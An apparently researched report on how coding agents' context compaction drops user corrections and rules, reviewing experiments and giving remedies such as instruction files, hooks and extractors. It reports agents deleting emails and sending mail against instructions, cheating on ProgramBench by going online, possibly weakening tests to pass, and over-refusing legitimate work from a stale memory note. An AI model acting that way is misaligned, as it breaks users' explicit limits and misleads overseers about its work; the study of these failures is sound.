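None of these studies separates corrections from other instructions. The constraints from SWE-chat probably include some corrections, because any explicit rule still in force counted, including one the user stated after the agent made a mistake. In the other tests, the instructions came before the agent had done anything wrong.

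Many corrections are the kinds of instruction that summaries lose most often. Baumann and colleagues found that the most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal but precisely corrects how the agent pursues it. Some of those corrections would count as process instructions or scope exclusions. Others would specify details of the code, which the agent can usually still find on disk.

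Researchers could use the same data to measure how many corrections survive compaction. Salle and colleagues' method records the user's exact words for each constraint and the message they came from, so researchers could check which constraints followed a mistake. Existing automatic labels aren't accurate enough for this. The model Baumann and colleagues used to sort user messages into corrections, rejections, failure reports and other messages agreed with human labels in only 67% of cases. Human annotators would have to check the messages, and 44 sessions may not contain enough corrections for a precise estimate.

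## Whether losing an instruction makes the agent break it

An agent won't necessarily break an instruction that a summary omits. It might never need to open the folder it was told not to edit, or it might follow a coding rule anyway because the surrounding code does. Retention rates therefore don't show how much harm compaction causes. Researchers have measured that harm for standing instructions, mostly ones given in advance, by comparing what the agent does with and without them, but no experiment has tested corrections separately.

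### The inbox experiment

In their inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues measured both whether a user's instruction survived compaction and whether the agent followed it. They filled a simulated mailbox with 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, so that the agent would pass a 100,000-token limit partway through. The delete tool had no approval step, so only the user's instruction to wait protected the emails. After compaction, a scripted user sent messages such as "Keep going", none of which authorized a deletion.

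The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, the violation rate depended on whether the summary had kept the instruction:

| Instruction in the summary | Sessions | Sessions with deletions | Rate |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Lost | 75 | 28 | 37% |
| Kept | 25 | 2 | 8% |

These 100 sessions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the researchers produced only 20 summaries and continued each one with five differently worded messages. The comparison is therefore between 15 summaries without the instruction and five with it. The absence of deletions before compaction also comes from just 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. A summary that lost the instruction may also have been misleading in other ways, like the one that described the task as deleting emails.

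Restating the instruction is a better test, because the summary and the mailbox stay the same. It reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the missing instruction explains a little over half of the 30. In one of the remaining failures, the agent wrote a statement that resembled approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

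Restating the rule may not have fully worked because the rest of the summary still conflicted with it. Chu planted a false approval in otherwise clean summaries, and small models then took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Replacing the false approval with filler cut this to one run, but keeping it and adding the true permissions at the end only cut it to 42. Restoring a lost correction may likewise do little if the summary's next steps still include the rejected approach.

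### Compliance with the full history

The inbox experiment had no runs in which the agent continued with its full history. CONPACT, the larger test suite in which Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long histories, compares results with full and compacted histories. After each history, the model receives a request to which the instruction applies and chooses between two responses, only one of which complies. For example, if the instruction is to use metric units, the request is to give the height of Mount Everest.

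Wang and colleagues summarize the results as *effective retention*:

(compliance after compaction − compliance without the instruction) ÷ (compliance with a reminder − compliance without the instruction)

"Without the instruction" means the full history with the instruction never stated, and "with a reminder" means the compacted context with the instruction added just before the request. A value of 0 means stating the instruction before compaction did no good, and 1 means it worked as well as a reminder. With summaries by gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt in the tool-use setting, the value was (60.7 − 46.1) ÷ (98.4 − 46.1), or about 0.28.

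A reminder right before the request is in an unusually favorable position, so compaction looks very harmful by comparison. When the model had the full history, with the instruction in the first message, it complied only 65.1% of the time, and compaction lowered that rate by 4.4 percentage points. Across the open-weight summarizers and all three settings, the drop ranged from 3 to 18 points.

Some models followed the user's instruction more often after compaction. Qwen3-30B-A3B complied 45.7% of the time with the full history and 59.8% with a summary by gpt-oss-120b. Gemma-4-E4B went from 39.3% to 45.8%. With the full history, both models complied barely more often than if the user had never stated the instruction, so losing it could hardly lower their compliance.

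The cost was much higher when gpt-oss-120b could act freely instead of choosing between two answers. Wang and colleagues tested this with six instructions whose violation is easy to detect, and gave the model tools for tasks such as sending or drafting an email:

| Context | Compliance, two choices | Compliance, free action |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Full history without the instruction | 43.3% | 27.8% |
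| Full history with the instruction | 66.0% | 73.4% |
| Compacted history | 49.3% | 31.8% |
| Compacted history with a reminder | 97.0% | 99.7% |

In one case, the user had told the agent to draft emails but never send them. After compaction, the user asked it to email Sarah about running late, and the agent sent the email. The free-action figures leave out responses that the judge couldn't classify. If those are counted in the way that narrows the gap most, compliance is still 62.7% with the full history and 41.3% after compaction.

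The constraints from GitHub issues are closer to coding work, and losing them seems to matter less. The model chose the compliant response 83% to 86% of the time after a written summary, although the summaries retained at most 28.6% of the constraints. A reminder raised compliance only to about 93%. A competent programmer would probably follow many of these constraints anyway, or could work them out from the rest of the session. Wang and colleagues couldn't check this because the agents had worked with the constraints from the start, so there was no history without them to compare.

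### Rules that weaken without compaction

The low compliance with full histories could also mean that the model ignores rules that are still in its context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested this in a scripted debugging session without compaction, in which the agent read eight formatting rules near the start. Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16. It followed a rule to include an incident number every time.

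Two of the three other models with comparable data showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B broke almost none of the rules. The contexts never grew much beyond 35,000 tokens, far below where a coding agent would compact. Formatting rules may not be typical, but if the same happens with prohibitions such as "Leave the migrations folder alone", an agent could start breaking them well before compaction, and the user might only notice after compaction.

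### Governance Decay

Chen's *Governance Decay* has the clearest evidence that losing a rule can change what an agent does. Each test gives the agent a rule, then a series of harmless requests, then a final request that conflicts with the rule. Chen checks the resulting tool call automatically, for example by looking for an email address outside the company.

The main experiment tested seven models in seven conditions, with 27 runs for each combination and 1,323 runs in total. When the rule was in the full context, no model broke it in any of 189 runs. After compaction, models broke it in 30% of runs overall, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini-3.5-flash to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

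Chen then had a language model judge whether the rule was still in the compacted context. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where it remained and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. These totals include runs in which Chen had deliberately interfered with the summary. In a recheck of 81 runs with ordinary compaction, agents broke the rule in none of the 18 where it remained and in 40% of the 63 where it didn't.

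Agents that had lost the rule usually didn't break it, even though the final request here directly invited a violation. The models in Chen's comparison also differ in both how well they summarize and how cautiously they act. Two further tests separate these two factors.

For one rule, Chen edited a single summary and gave both versions to GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back. Nothing else in the summary changed, so the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 also followed the rule in every run with an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens. Chen takes this as evidence that context length wasn't the problem, but the system prompt and tool descriptions in Claude Code or Codex alone take up more than 5,900 tokens.

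### Swapping the summarizer

For the other test, Chen had each of three models continue from summaries written by itself and by the other two. Each figure is the share of 15 runs in which the agent broke the rule:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

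GLM-5.1 seemed reliable in the main experiment because its own summaries usually kept the rule. It broke the rule about half the time when it was given DeepSeek's summaries instead.

The table shows that both the summarizer and the agent affected how often the rule was broken, although Chen attributes the failure to the summarizer alone. Averaged over the three agents, violations ranged from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. Averaged over the three summarizers, they ranged from 29% with Claude as the agent to 55% with DeepSeek. The summarizer's effect was therefore about twice as large as the agent's. Given the same DeepSeek summaries, Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek did.

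### Why local rules suffer most

Five of Chen's nine rules were arbitrary company policies, and the other four were safety norms that models tend to follow without being told. Compaction raised violations of the company policies by 50 percentage points on average, and violations of the safety norms by only 6:

| Rule | Increase in violations (percentage points) |
| :- | -: |
| Write emails only in English | 67 |
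| Don't email anyone outside the company | 62 |
| Send status reports through the approved channel | 43 |
| Don't spend more than $100 | 43 |
| Deploy only to the approved region | 33 |
| Don't delete production data | 14 |
| Don't read private SSH keys | 10 |
| Don't disclose social security numbers | 0 |
| Don't disable audit logging | 0 |

A model trained not to disclose social security numbers will usually refuse whether or not the summary includes the rule. But it can't learn from training which region a particular company deploys to. If the summary omits the rule about the region, the model does what would normally be helpful, and that includes most of the forbidden actions in the upper part of the table.

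Most corrections to coding agents are local in the same way. "Use employee_id, not id" depends on how one company imports its data. A correction also differs from a rule stated in advance because the agent has already made the mistake at least once without it. If the mistake came from one of the model's habits, losing the correction is likely to bring it back. This suggests that agents will break a lost correction more often than the average lost standing instruction, though no one has tested this. The argument is weaker for random slips, which might not recur anyway, and for corrections that are visible in the code.

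The effect also depended on how the agent received the rule. In a separate test with three models and the five company policies, compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule was in a user message, 45 when it was a stored memory and 33 when it came from a tool. Violations didn't increase when the rule was in the system prompt, which the harness kept. User corrections arrive as user messages, so they fall in the group with the largest increase unless the harness copies those messages forward, as Codex's local procedure does.

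### Rule-breaking on ProgramBench

On ProgramBench, where agents had to rebuild a program without copying it or using the internet, summaries lost many of the rules. Salle and colleagues write that cheating in their runs began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why it started. Their detailed counts show that this is true of only one of the three models:

| When the run first broke a rule | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
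| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Before any compaction | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| After compaction, with the rule in the latest summary | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| After compaction, with the rule missing from it | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Unclear | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 typically broke a rule within about the first 30 steps of a 1,400-step run, while its context still contained the rules in their original wording, so better summaries couldn't have prevented that. An agent that is already cheating might also be less likely to restate the rule in its summary, and then the violation would cause the loss of the rule.

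Most of the two GPT models' rule violations came after a summary had omitted the rule. However, their summaries omitted most rules at almost every compaction, so most violations would follow an omission even if omissions had no effect.

Salle and colleagues took the runs with no violations before the first compaction and checked each rule after each compaction. Agents broke 23 of the 3,940 rules missing from the summary (0.6%) before the next compaction, and 3 of the 1,040 rules the summary had kept (0.3%). The rate was about twice as high for missing rules, but with so few violations the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.33). All 26 violations broke the ban on internet access.

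A missing rule isn't enough to make these agents cheat. They can usually continue the task honestly, and most have no reason to go online at a given moment. Chen's tests, by contrast, always ended with a request to do what the rule forbade.

### Real coding sessions

Salle and colleagues also followed the 269 constraints from real Claude Code sessions to see what the agent did after compaction. About half of the constraints that the summary had lost never became relevant again. Among all constraints that did become relevant again, the agent violated 7 of 24 lost ones (29%) and 26 of 137 retained ones (19%). This difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.28).

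Loss seemed to matter most for process instructions, which tell the agent how to work. Agents violated four of the seven lost process instructions and three of the 19 retained ones. For scope exclusions, such as "don't touch X", they violated none of the six lost instructions and one of the 19 retained ones. These groups are too small for firm conclusions, especially since a comparison of several categories will probably show a large gap in one of them by chance.

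Of the 33 violations, 26 involved a constraint that was still in the summary. If agents had violated the 24 lost constraints at the same 19% rate as the retained ones, there would have been four or five violations of lost constraints instead of seven. By that rough estimate, perfect summaries would have prevented two or three of the 33 violations across 44 sessions. The true effect could be several times larger, or zero.

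When an agent fails to follow a user's correction, compaction is therefore less likely to be the cause than it seems. Even after a compaction, the agent has more often ignored the instruction than lost it, at least in Claude Code sessions like these.

### Applying the scripted tests to coding agents

Chen's results establish that losing a rule can cause violations, but the 30% rate probably doesn't apply to coding sessions. Several features of the tests push it up:

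- **The final request always conflicts with the rule.** In the real sessions, about half of the lost constraints never came up again.
- **The agent has nothing to check.** Chen's scenarios supply all the necessary data and call for a single action. A coding agent takes many steps and may find the rule in a file, or see from the existing code how the user wants things done.
- **The summaries are very short.** Violations fell from 28% with a 15-word limit to 7% with a 300-word limit. Even Cursor's short summaries, at about 1,000 tokens, are longer than that.

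The tests are too mild in other ways. The main experiment used one compaction per run, but long sessions have many. When Chen repeated the compaction, violations rose from 0% to 78% after four rounds. The contexts were also short, and Wang and colleagues found that summaries of longer histories lose more instructions.

The effect also appeared outside Chen's own harness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the rule in 65% of 20 runs with a summarizing memory built in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, and in 95% with the ready-made summarizer from the related LangMem library. GLM-5.1, which had never broken a rule after compaction in the main experiment, did so in 70% of runs with LangMem. LangGraph and LangMem are components for developers, though, and Chen didn't test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

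The inbox experiment has a similar weakness. Its scripted user told the agent to keep going until the end of the session, while a real user might have noticed the first deletion and objected. However, coding agents often run for hours without anyone watching.

Two recent studies use methods that could show whether losing an instruction makes a coding agent break it. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) restarts an agent several times from the same environment state, using the context from just before compaction in some runs and from just after it in others. Both sets of runs start with the same earlier mistakes, so a difference in outcomes must come from compaction or from chance.

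*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compares the real summary with the full history and with simple truncation to the same length. For each, it samples 24 possible next actions without carrying them out. It found that summaries weaken the influence of recent events on what the agent does next, but it couldn't fully determine whether information was missing, distorted, or present but unused. Adding the lost correction to the summary as a further condition, as Chen did with a rule, would separate missing information from the other two causes. This would require sessions in which a user corrected the agent before compaction and the same situation arose again afterwards.

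## What users can do to keep a correction

Users have little control over how a coding agent compacts a session, but they can choose where to put a correction. A correction that exists only in the chat survives only if the summarizer keeps it. If the correction is in an instruction file, the agent reloads it word for word after compaction, though the model may still ignore it. A script that blocks the mistake works even if the model has lost the correction. The vendors' documentation explains how these options work but gives no success rates.

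### Restating the correction

The simplest remedy is to type the correction again after compaction. This puts the exact words near the end of the context, where they are most likely to influence the model. In Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, restating a standing instruction prevented more than half of the violations.

Users can restate a correction after compaction, but they have to notice the compaction and remember which corrections still apply. Because most compactions happen mid-task, the agent may act on the summary before the user can respond. The restated correction is also an ordinary message, so the next compaction may lose it again.

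ytrofr, in *Claude Code Guide*, recommends explicit wording, such as "Remember: use employee_id not id", on the grounds that it survives better than an implied correction. This is advice rather than a measurement, though it fits the finding that summarizers keep emphatic instructions more often. In Claude Code, the word "remember" can also have a second effect. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the agent saves what users ask it to remember in its automatic memory, which is on disk.

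### Guiding the summary

Claude Code's /compact command accepts instructions for the summarizer, such as Anthropic's example "/compact focus on the auth bug fix". A focus like this could lead the summarizer to drop a correction about something else. Asking for the corrections themselves is safer, for example with "/compact List every correction of mine that still applies, in my exact words".

Users can tell the summarizer what to keep when they start a compaction themselves. For automatic compaction, Anthropic suggests adding a line to CLAUDE.md that begins "When compacting, always preserve" and lists what to keep. A hook can supply similar instructions. Neither method guarantees that a correction will survive. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that summarizers can lose rules even when told to keep them all.

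The /rewind command gives more control because it can leave part of the conversation unsummarized. The user picks one of their earlier messages and chooses between two options that Anthropic describes:

- **Summarize from here** condenses everything from that message onward and leaves the earlier conversation intact. If a two-hour debugging session followed a correction, the user can pick the first message after the correction.
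- **Summarize up to here** condenses everything before that message and keeps the later ones. This suits a recent correction. Picking a message from before the agent's mistake also keeps whatever the correction referred to.

Either way, the correction stays in the context word for word, but only until the next full compaction.

Codex users can replace the compaction prompt, but only for compaction that runs locally. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* listed two settings for this in April 2026, one for a short prompt and an experimental one that loads a prompt from a file. *Codex CLI Context Compaction* explains that Codex ignores both settings with OpenAI's own models, because compaction for those models happens on the server. According to a source-code analysis, *reverse engineering / codex cli / context compaction*, the request to the server contains the history and Codex's general instructions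 but no compaction prompt.

A custom prompt can also make Codex more likely to lose corrections, because it replaces the built-in instruction to include constraints and user preferences. The sample prompt in *Codex CLI Context Compaction* covers the current task, modified files, decisions, blockers and next steps, but not user corrections. Codex reduces this risk by copying recent user messages.

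### Compacting early or late

Users can also influence when compaction happens. In Claude Code, "/autocompact 500k" sets the trigger at 500,000 tokens. Codex has a similar setting, but it can only make compaction happen earlier than the default. According to *Mastering Context Compaction in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI added this restriction because compaction kept failing when the context overflowed.

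Salle and colleagues tested compaction triggers from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on three benchmarks. Task scores didn't measurably change for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench with the trigger at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with it at 260,000 or higher. Its ProgramBench scores stayed roughly flat. Results on PostTrainBench, a test of training small language models, varied too much to support a conclusion.

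These scores measure whether the agent did the task, not whether it kept the user's corrections. With compaction triggered at 160,000 tokens, the two GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run. At 380,000, the three models averaged 0.7 to 2.0. Summaries on ProgramBench lost more rules as compactions accumulated, so a user who compacts early could get the same task score but lose more instructions. The test also provides little evidence about very late compaction, since its highest trigger was 38% of a million-token window.

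Waiting too long to compact is risky, however, because summarizers keep fewer instructions from long histories and models become less accurate as the context fills. In a summary of Anthropic's advice from April 2026, danyuchn calls a nearly full window the worst time to compact and recommends compacting at the end of each small task. At that point, the user knows what comes next and can tell the summarizer which corrections still matter. A few compactions at such moments probably preserve corrections better than many automatic ones, although no experiment has compared the two.

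Reducing tool output postpones compaction without this trade-off. Anthropic suggests giving large reading tasks to a subagent, which has its own context window and returns only a summary. Codex can cap how much of each tool's output it stores, and Vaughan shows a limit of 12,000 tokens.

### Starting a new session with a written handoff

When two corrections on the same issue have failed, Anthropic recommends that the user run /clear, which empties the context, and write a better prompt that includes what they have learned. The old context is full of failed attempts. Anthropic says a clean session with a better prompt "almost always outperforms" a long one with many corrections, but it cites no data for this.

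Users can also rewind the session to a point before the agent's mistake. According to weihaoqu's *Claude Code Session Management & 1M Context*, Anthropic recommends this when the agent has taken a wrong approach, because it keeps the useful file reads and drops the failed attempt. Rewinding also removes the correction, so the user has to restate it in the next prompt.

For longer work, the user can write a handoff that carries the state of the task into a fresh session. Anthropic recommends that a specification for such a session name the files involved, state what is out of scope and end with a test that shows the feature works. The handoff should also list the corrections that still apply and the approaches the user has rejected, with reasons.

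A handoff is also a summary, and an agent that drafts one may leave out a correction, but the user can read and edit it before any agent relies on it. The new session will eventually compact too, and in Wang and colleagues' tests, most summarizers retained instructions from the opening message least often. Rules that should outlast the task therefore belong in a file that the harness reloads.

joeblackwaslike automated the handoff with a hook that blocks Claude Code's compaction and has a separate Claude process write a prompt for a new session. Blocking only buys time. If Claude Code was compacting ahead of the limit, Anthropic's *Hooks reference* explains, the session simply continues uncompacted. If the context has already exceeded the limit, the current request fails.

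### Automatic memory

Claude Code's auto memory can save a correction without any effort from the user. The model writes four kinds of notes, and one of them, "feedback", is for corrections and for approaches the user has confirmed. The notes are stored on disk, so compacting the context doesn't change them.

The model selects what to save based on whether it would be useful in a future conversation, so a correction that matters only for the next three hours may not be saved. Anthropic also says that Claude skips anything it can work out from the code, including debugging fixes. "Use employee_id, not id" could look like a debugging fix once the query works, even though the code may not show the reason for it, which is that id values change at every re-import.

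Claude Code may reload only part of a saved correction. Each note has its own file, and an index called MEMORY.md lists the notes, one per line. Only the index loads automatically, up to its size limit. The model has to open a note's file to get the details, so the index line needs to contain the rule, not just a topic such as "Migrations: user feedback".

When the index exceeds the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to rewrite it by moving detail into other files and merging or dropping old entries. This is another round of summarizing, so a correction can again become vaguer or disappear.

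A wrong note can do more harm than a wrong summary because it outlives the session. Suppose a user says "Leave the migrations folder alone" during a release, and the model records "Never change the database structure". That note stays until the user or the model edits or deletes it, and its index line loads in every session on that project. Months later, the agent may refuse a legitimate request. The user can fix this by opening the note with the /memory command and correcting or deleting it. Objecting in the chat isn't a lasting fix, because the note will load again in the next session.

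Auto memory notes also stay on one machine, so teammates and cloud sessions don't get them. Ordinary subagents don't load them either. Anyone relying on these notes for an important correction should check that Claude Code reported saving a memory, then read what it saved.

Codex's memory feature is a weaker remedy for compaction. It was off by default in April 2026. According to OpenAI, it draws on past sessions that have been idle for a minimum time, six hours by default, and adds memories to future sessions. It therefore wouldn't restore a correction made in the morning if the same session were compacted that afternoon.

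### Instruction files

Writing a correction into an instruction file lets the user control its wording and whether it loads. Text in the root CLAUDE.md file in Claude Code, or in AGENTS.md in Codex, does not depend on the compaction summary. In Cursor, the closest equivalent is a rule configured to apply in every chat.

Anthropic advises adding to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake twice, when a code review catches something Claude should have known, when the user retypes a correction from the previous session, or when a new teammate would need the same information. Waiting for a second mistake is reasonable if the first caused little trouble. If a repeat would cause a lot of trouble, or the session is about to compact, it makes more sense to add the correction at once.

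The choice of file matters:

- Path-specific rules and those in a subfolder's CLAUDE.md don't return immediately after compaction, so Anthropic recommends moving a rule to the root file if it must persist.
- CLAUDE.local.md holds personal instructions that the user doesn't want to share. By default, though, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no project CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md. In a project that relies on AGENTS.md, saving one correction in a new CLAUDE.local.md therefore makes Claude Code stop loading the project's other instructions, unless the user changes a setting.
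- Teams that use several products can keep shared rules in AGENTS.md and have CLAUDE.md import it.

Saving a correction in CLAUDE.md does not guarantee that Claude will follow it. Anthropic explains that the file reaches the model as a user message, which Claude treats as context, not as enforced configuration. Specific instructions such as "Use 2-space indentation" work better than vague ones such as "Format code properly". It also helps to delete any older line that the correction contradicts, and Claude Code's "/doctor prompt-audit" command looks for such conflicts.

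Each added line also makes Claude slightly less likely to follow the others, so Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file. Anthropic says that if Claude keeps breaking a rule in the file, the file is probably too long and the rule is getting lost. It suggests keeping a line only if removing it would cause mistakes.

Most worthwhile corrections belong in CLAUDE.md because the agent has already made the mistake without them, but general advice might not. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It recommends keeping CLAUDE.md short and using most of it for "gotchas", the project's hidden traps. Users can make room for corrections by cutting advice the model would follow anyway.

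According to the same post, auto memory has replaced CLAUDE.md as the usual place to save things. CLAUDE.md is still safer for a correction that must survive compaction, because the user chooses the words and the whole file loads.

### Hooks around compaction

Hooks let users add text at set points without relying on the model to look for it. As of November 2026, Anthropic lists these events for Claude Code, among others:

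| Event | When the script runs | What the script can do |
| :- | :- | :- |
| PreCompact | Before compaction | Give the summarizer instructions, or block compaction |
| PostCompact | After compaction | Read and save the summary, but not change it |
| SessionStart, set to "compact" | After compaction, as the session resumes | Add text to the new context |
| UserPromptSubmit | When the user sends a message | Add text alongside the message |
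| PreToolUse | Before the agent uses a tool | Block the action and tell the model why |
| PostToolUse | After the agent uses a tool | Add text beside the result |
| Stop | When the agent finishes responding | Make the agent continue working |

The SessionStart hook is the best of these for restoring a correction, because its output goes straight into the new context. The user can keep current corrections in a small file and have the hook print it after every compaction. This suits rules that are too temporary for CLAUDE.md, such as a ban that lasts until Friday's release. The user has to keep the file up to date, or the hook will restore rules that no longer apply.

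Text from a PreCompact hook reaches only the summarizer, which may not follow it. A PostCompact hook adds nothing to the context, but it receives the full summary, so users of the terminal version can have the hook's script save the summary to a file and then check whether a correction survived. The script can also send a desktop notification so that the user knows when to restate a correction.

A PostToolUse hook can supply a correction right after the agent makes a mistake, however long ago the user first gave that correction. In Anthropic's example, the agent edits a generated file, and the hook adds a note that the file is generated, with the name of the source file to edit instead.

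Anthropic recommends writing this text as factual statements, such as "The deployment target is production", because text that looks like a system command can trigger Claude's defenses against malicious instructions. Text over 10,000 characters goes into a file, and the model gets only the path and a preview of up to 2,000 characters.

Codex has some of the same hook events, though its hooks were still under development and off by default in April 2026. By May, they included PreCompact, PostCompact, SessionStart and PreToolUse, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.129* (2026).

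### Checks that block the mistake

The methods described so far add text to the model's context and rely on the model to follow it. A PreToolUse hook can instead block the action. The hook is a script that receives the details of each tool call from Claude Code before the call runs and can refuse it. The rule is in the script's code, so it still applies when the context window fills. A refusal also includes the reason, so an agent that has lost the correction sees it again when it tries to violate it.

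A badly configured hook may block nothing. If the script crashes, times out or has the wrong path, Claude Code may show an error, but by default the action goes ahead. Exit code 1, the usual Unix code for failure, doesn't block the action either, because the code for blocking is 2. Recent versions have a setting, onFailure, that blocks the action when the hook fails.

A hook that runs only when Claude Code uses its editing tools also won't catch file changes the agent makes with a shell command. For hard bans, Anthropic recommends permission rules, which the harness itself enforces.

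Some corrections are better enforced by a test. For example, a test could import the staff data twice and check that the leave report still matches each person to the right record. This would catch the mistake whichever agent or person made it, whereas a ban on the word "id" would also block legitimate uses in other tables. A linter, a program that checks source code for set patterns, can catch violations of naming and formatting rules.

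Tests catch a mistake only after the agent has made it, and only if the tests run. A Stop hook can run them whenever the agent tries to finish and keep it working if they fail, although Claude Code lets the agent stop after the hook has blocked it eight times in a row. The agent might also weaken a test to make it pass, so the user should review changes to the test files.

Many corrections, such as "make the error messages friendlier", don't reduce to a fixed check. For these, Claude Code can have a second model judge the action against a written question. The correction then doesn't depend on the session's memory, but the second model may misjudge the action, a risk that a fixed check avoids.

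### From a chat message to an enforced check

In the constructed session, the user wrote "Leave the migrations folder alone" after the agent created a migration. Suppose the reason is that another team writes all the migrations. The user could make the correction last as follows:

1. **Write it so that it makes sense on its own.** The entry should give the scope, the reason and an alternative: "Don't create, edit or delete files in migrations/, including with commands that generate them. The database team writes all migrations. If a task needs one, describe it and ask."
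2. **Put it in the root instruction file.** A rule tied to the migrations folder would be a poor choice. It loads when the agent works with a file there, but an agent can generate a new migration with a command and never open one.
3. **Block direct edits.** A permission rule or a PreToolUse hook can refuse any edit in the folder. Anthropic uses this very case as an example of a hook that users can ask Claude to write.
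4. **Catch changes made through commands.** A Stop hook can use the version-control program Git to look for uncommitted changes in the folder:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
if [ -n "$(git status --porcelain -- migrations/)" ]; then
  echo "The database team writes all migrations. Undo only your own changes in migrations/." >&2
  exit 2
fi
```

5. **Test it.** The user asks the agent to change a file in the folder and confirms that Claude Code refuses, since a mistyped path could leave the hook doing nothing.

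The script doesn't detect changes the agent has already committed. A check on the team's server that compares the whole branch with the main version would find them before the merge.

If the summary omits the correction but includes the task of speeding up the slow report query, the agent may try to write a migration for a new index. Claude Code then blocks the write and gives the agent the reason. If the agent generates the migration with a command instead, the Stop hook finds the new file and sends the agent back to remove it.

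This takes perhaps ten minutes to set up, too long for most corrections. It makes sense when the mistake would be serious, hard to notice or likely to recur. A line in the instruction file is enough for a preference about variable names, and the chat message is enough for a one-time change to a diagram.

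## How agent software can protect corrections during compaction

A harness can identify the user's text because user messages arrive separately from tool output and the model's replies. It could protect corrections without any effort from the user, for example by copying them into the new context without summarizing them or by keeping them in a list. Researchers have tested several such designs, but they measured either task success or whether rules stated in advance survived. The results below therefore apply at best to standing instructions, not to corrections made after a mistake.

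### Asking the summarizer to keep instructions

The smallest change is to add a sentence to the summarization prompt. When Wang and colleagues tried this on their chat histories, the summaries kept more of the instructions but still lost most of them. Compliance rose from 54.6% to 65.5% with gpt-oss-120b as the summarizer and from 56.2% to 71.2% with Qwen3-30B-A3B. A model that had never received the instruction complied 51.2% of the time, so even 71.2% is closer to that baseline than to full compliance.

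The sentence adds very few tokens, so there is little reason to leave it out. But the summarizer still has to find a few short instructions in 100,000 tokens while also describing the task. The harness can't check whether the summarizer found them all, because it has no list to compare the summary with.

### Copying user messages unchanged

A harness can also copy the latest user messages word for word into the new context, up to a token limit, as Codex's local procedure does. Copying them requires no model call.

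The share of user messages that a fixed limit preserves depends on how much the user types. A limit of 10,000 tokens would hold about 166 messages if the average message were 60 tokens long. The tool-use histories that Wang and colleagues assembled averaged nine user messages per 100,000 tokens. At that rate, a million-token session contains 90 messages, and all of them fit. A user who supervises the agent closely might send 30 messages per 100,000 tokens, or 300 in the session, and the harness would keep only the latest 55%.

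One pasted log can use up most of the space kept for user messages. If the user pastes 8,000 tokens of test output, only 2,000 tokens remain, enough for about 33 other messages. For a user who sends 30 messages per 100,000 tokens, that covers roughly the last 110,000 tokens of the session. A cap on each message would help. With a cap of 300 tokens, ten pasted logs would take up 3,000 tokens in total. However, the harness would have to cut the log and keep the user's own words, which may come before, after or between pasted passages.

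A copied message may make no sense without the reply it answered. The harness could store the last 100 tokens of the preceding reply with each message, but then only about 60 exchanges would fit in the same 10,000 tokens.

If a user withdraws a rule, the copied messages never include the rule without the withdrawal, because this design drops the oldest messages first. But an exception, such as "You can edit the ones in the test folder", may stay in the context after the ban it modifies is gone.

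### A separate list of instructions

Wang and colleagues built an extractor that keeps standing instructions in a list outside the conversation. It is a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, with no additional training. After each user message, it works as follows:

1. The extractor reads the new message, the assistant's previous reply and the current list. It uses the reply only to interpret phrases such as "do that going forward", and the list only to avoid duplicates.
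2. It decides whether the message contains an instruction that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. If this is unclear, it records nothing.
3. It rewrites each instruction it finds as one sentence, adds a short quotation from the message as evidence, and appends the entry to the list.

At compaction, the harness adds the list, S, after the summary, so in the earlier notation the model's next reply becomes M(C(H) + S + u). The summarizer never rewrites S, so repeated compaction can't degrade it.

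The results were far better than with summaries alone:

| Histories | Retention in compacted text | Retention in list | Compliance without list | Compliance with list | Compliance with a reminder |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

These are averages over six compaction methods, two of which don't write summaries. The list raised compliance almost as high as a reminder given just before the request, partly because it is in nearly the same favorable position at the end of the context.

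The extractor is also fast because it skips tool output. It took 0.03 seconds on a research history with one user message and at most 12.93 seconds on the chat histories, which averaged 257 user messages. That is about 0.05 seconds per message. A harness could also spread the work over the session.

A small model seems better suited to extracting corrections than to writing the whole summary, because the extractor only has to judge one message at a time. When Salle and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before on PaperBench, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18.

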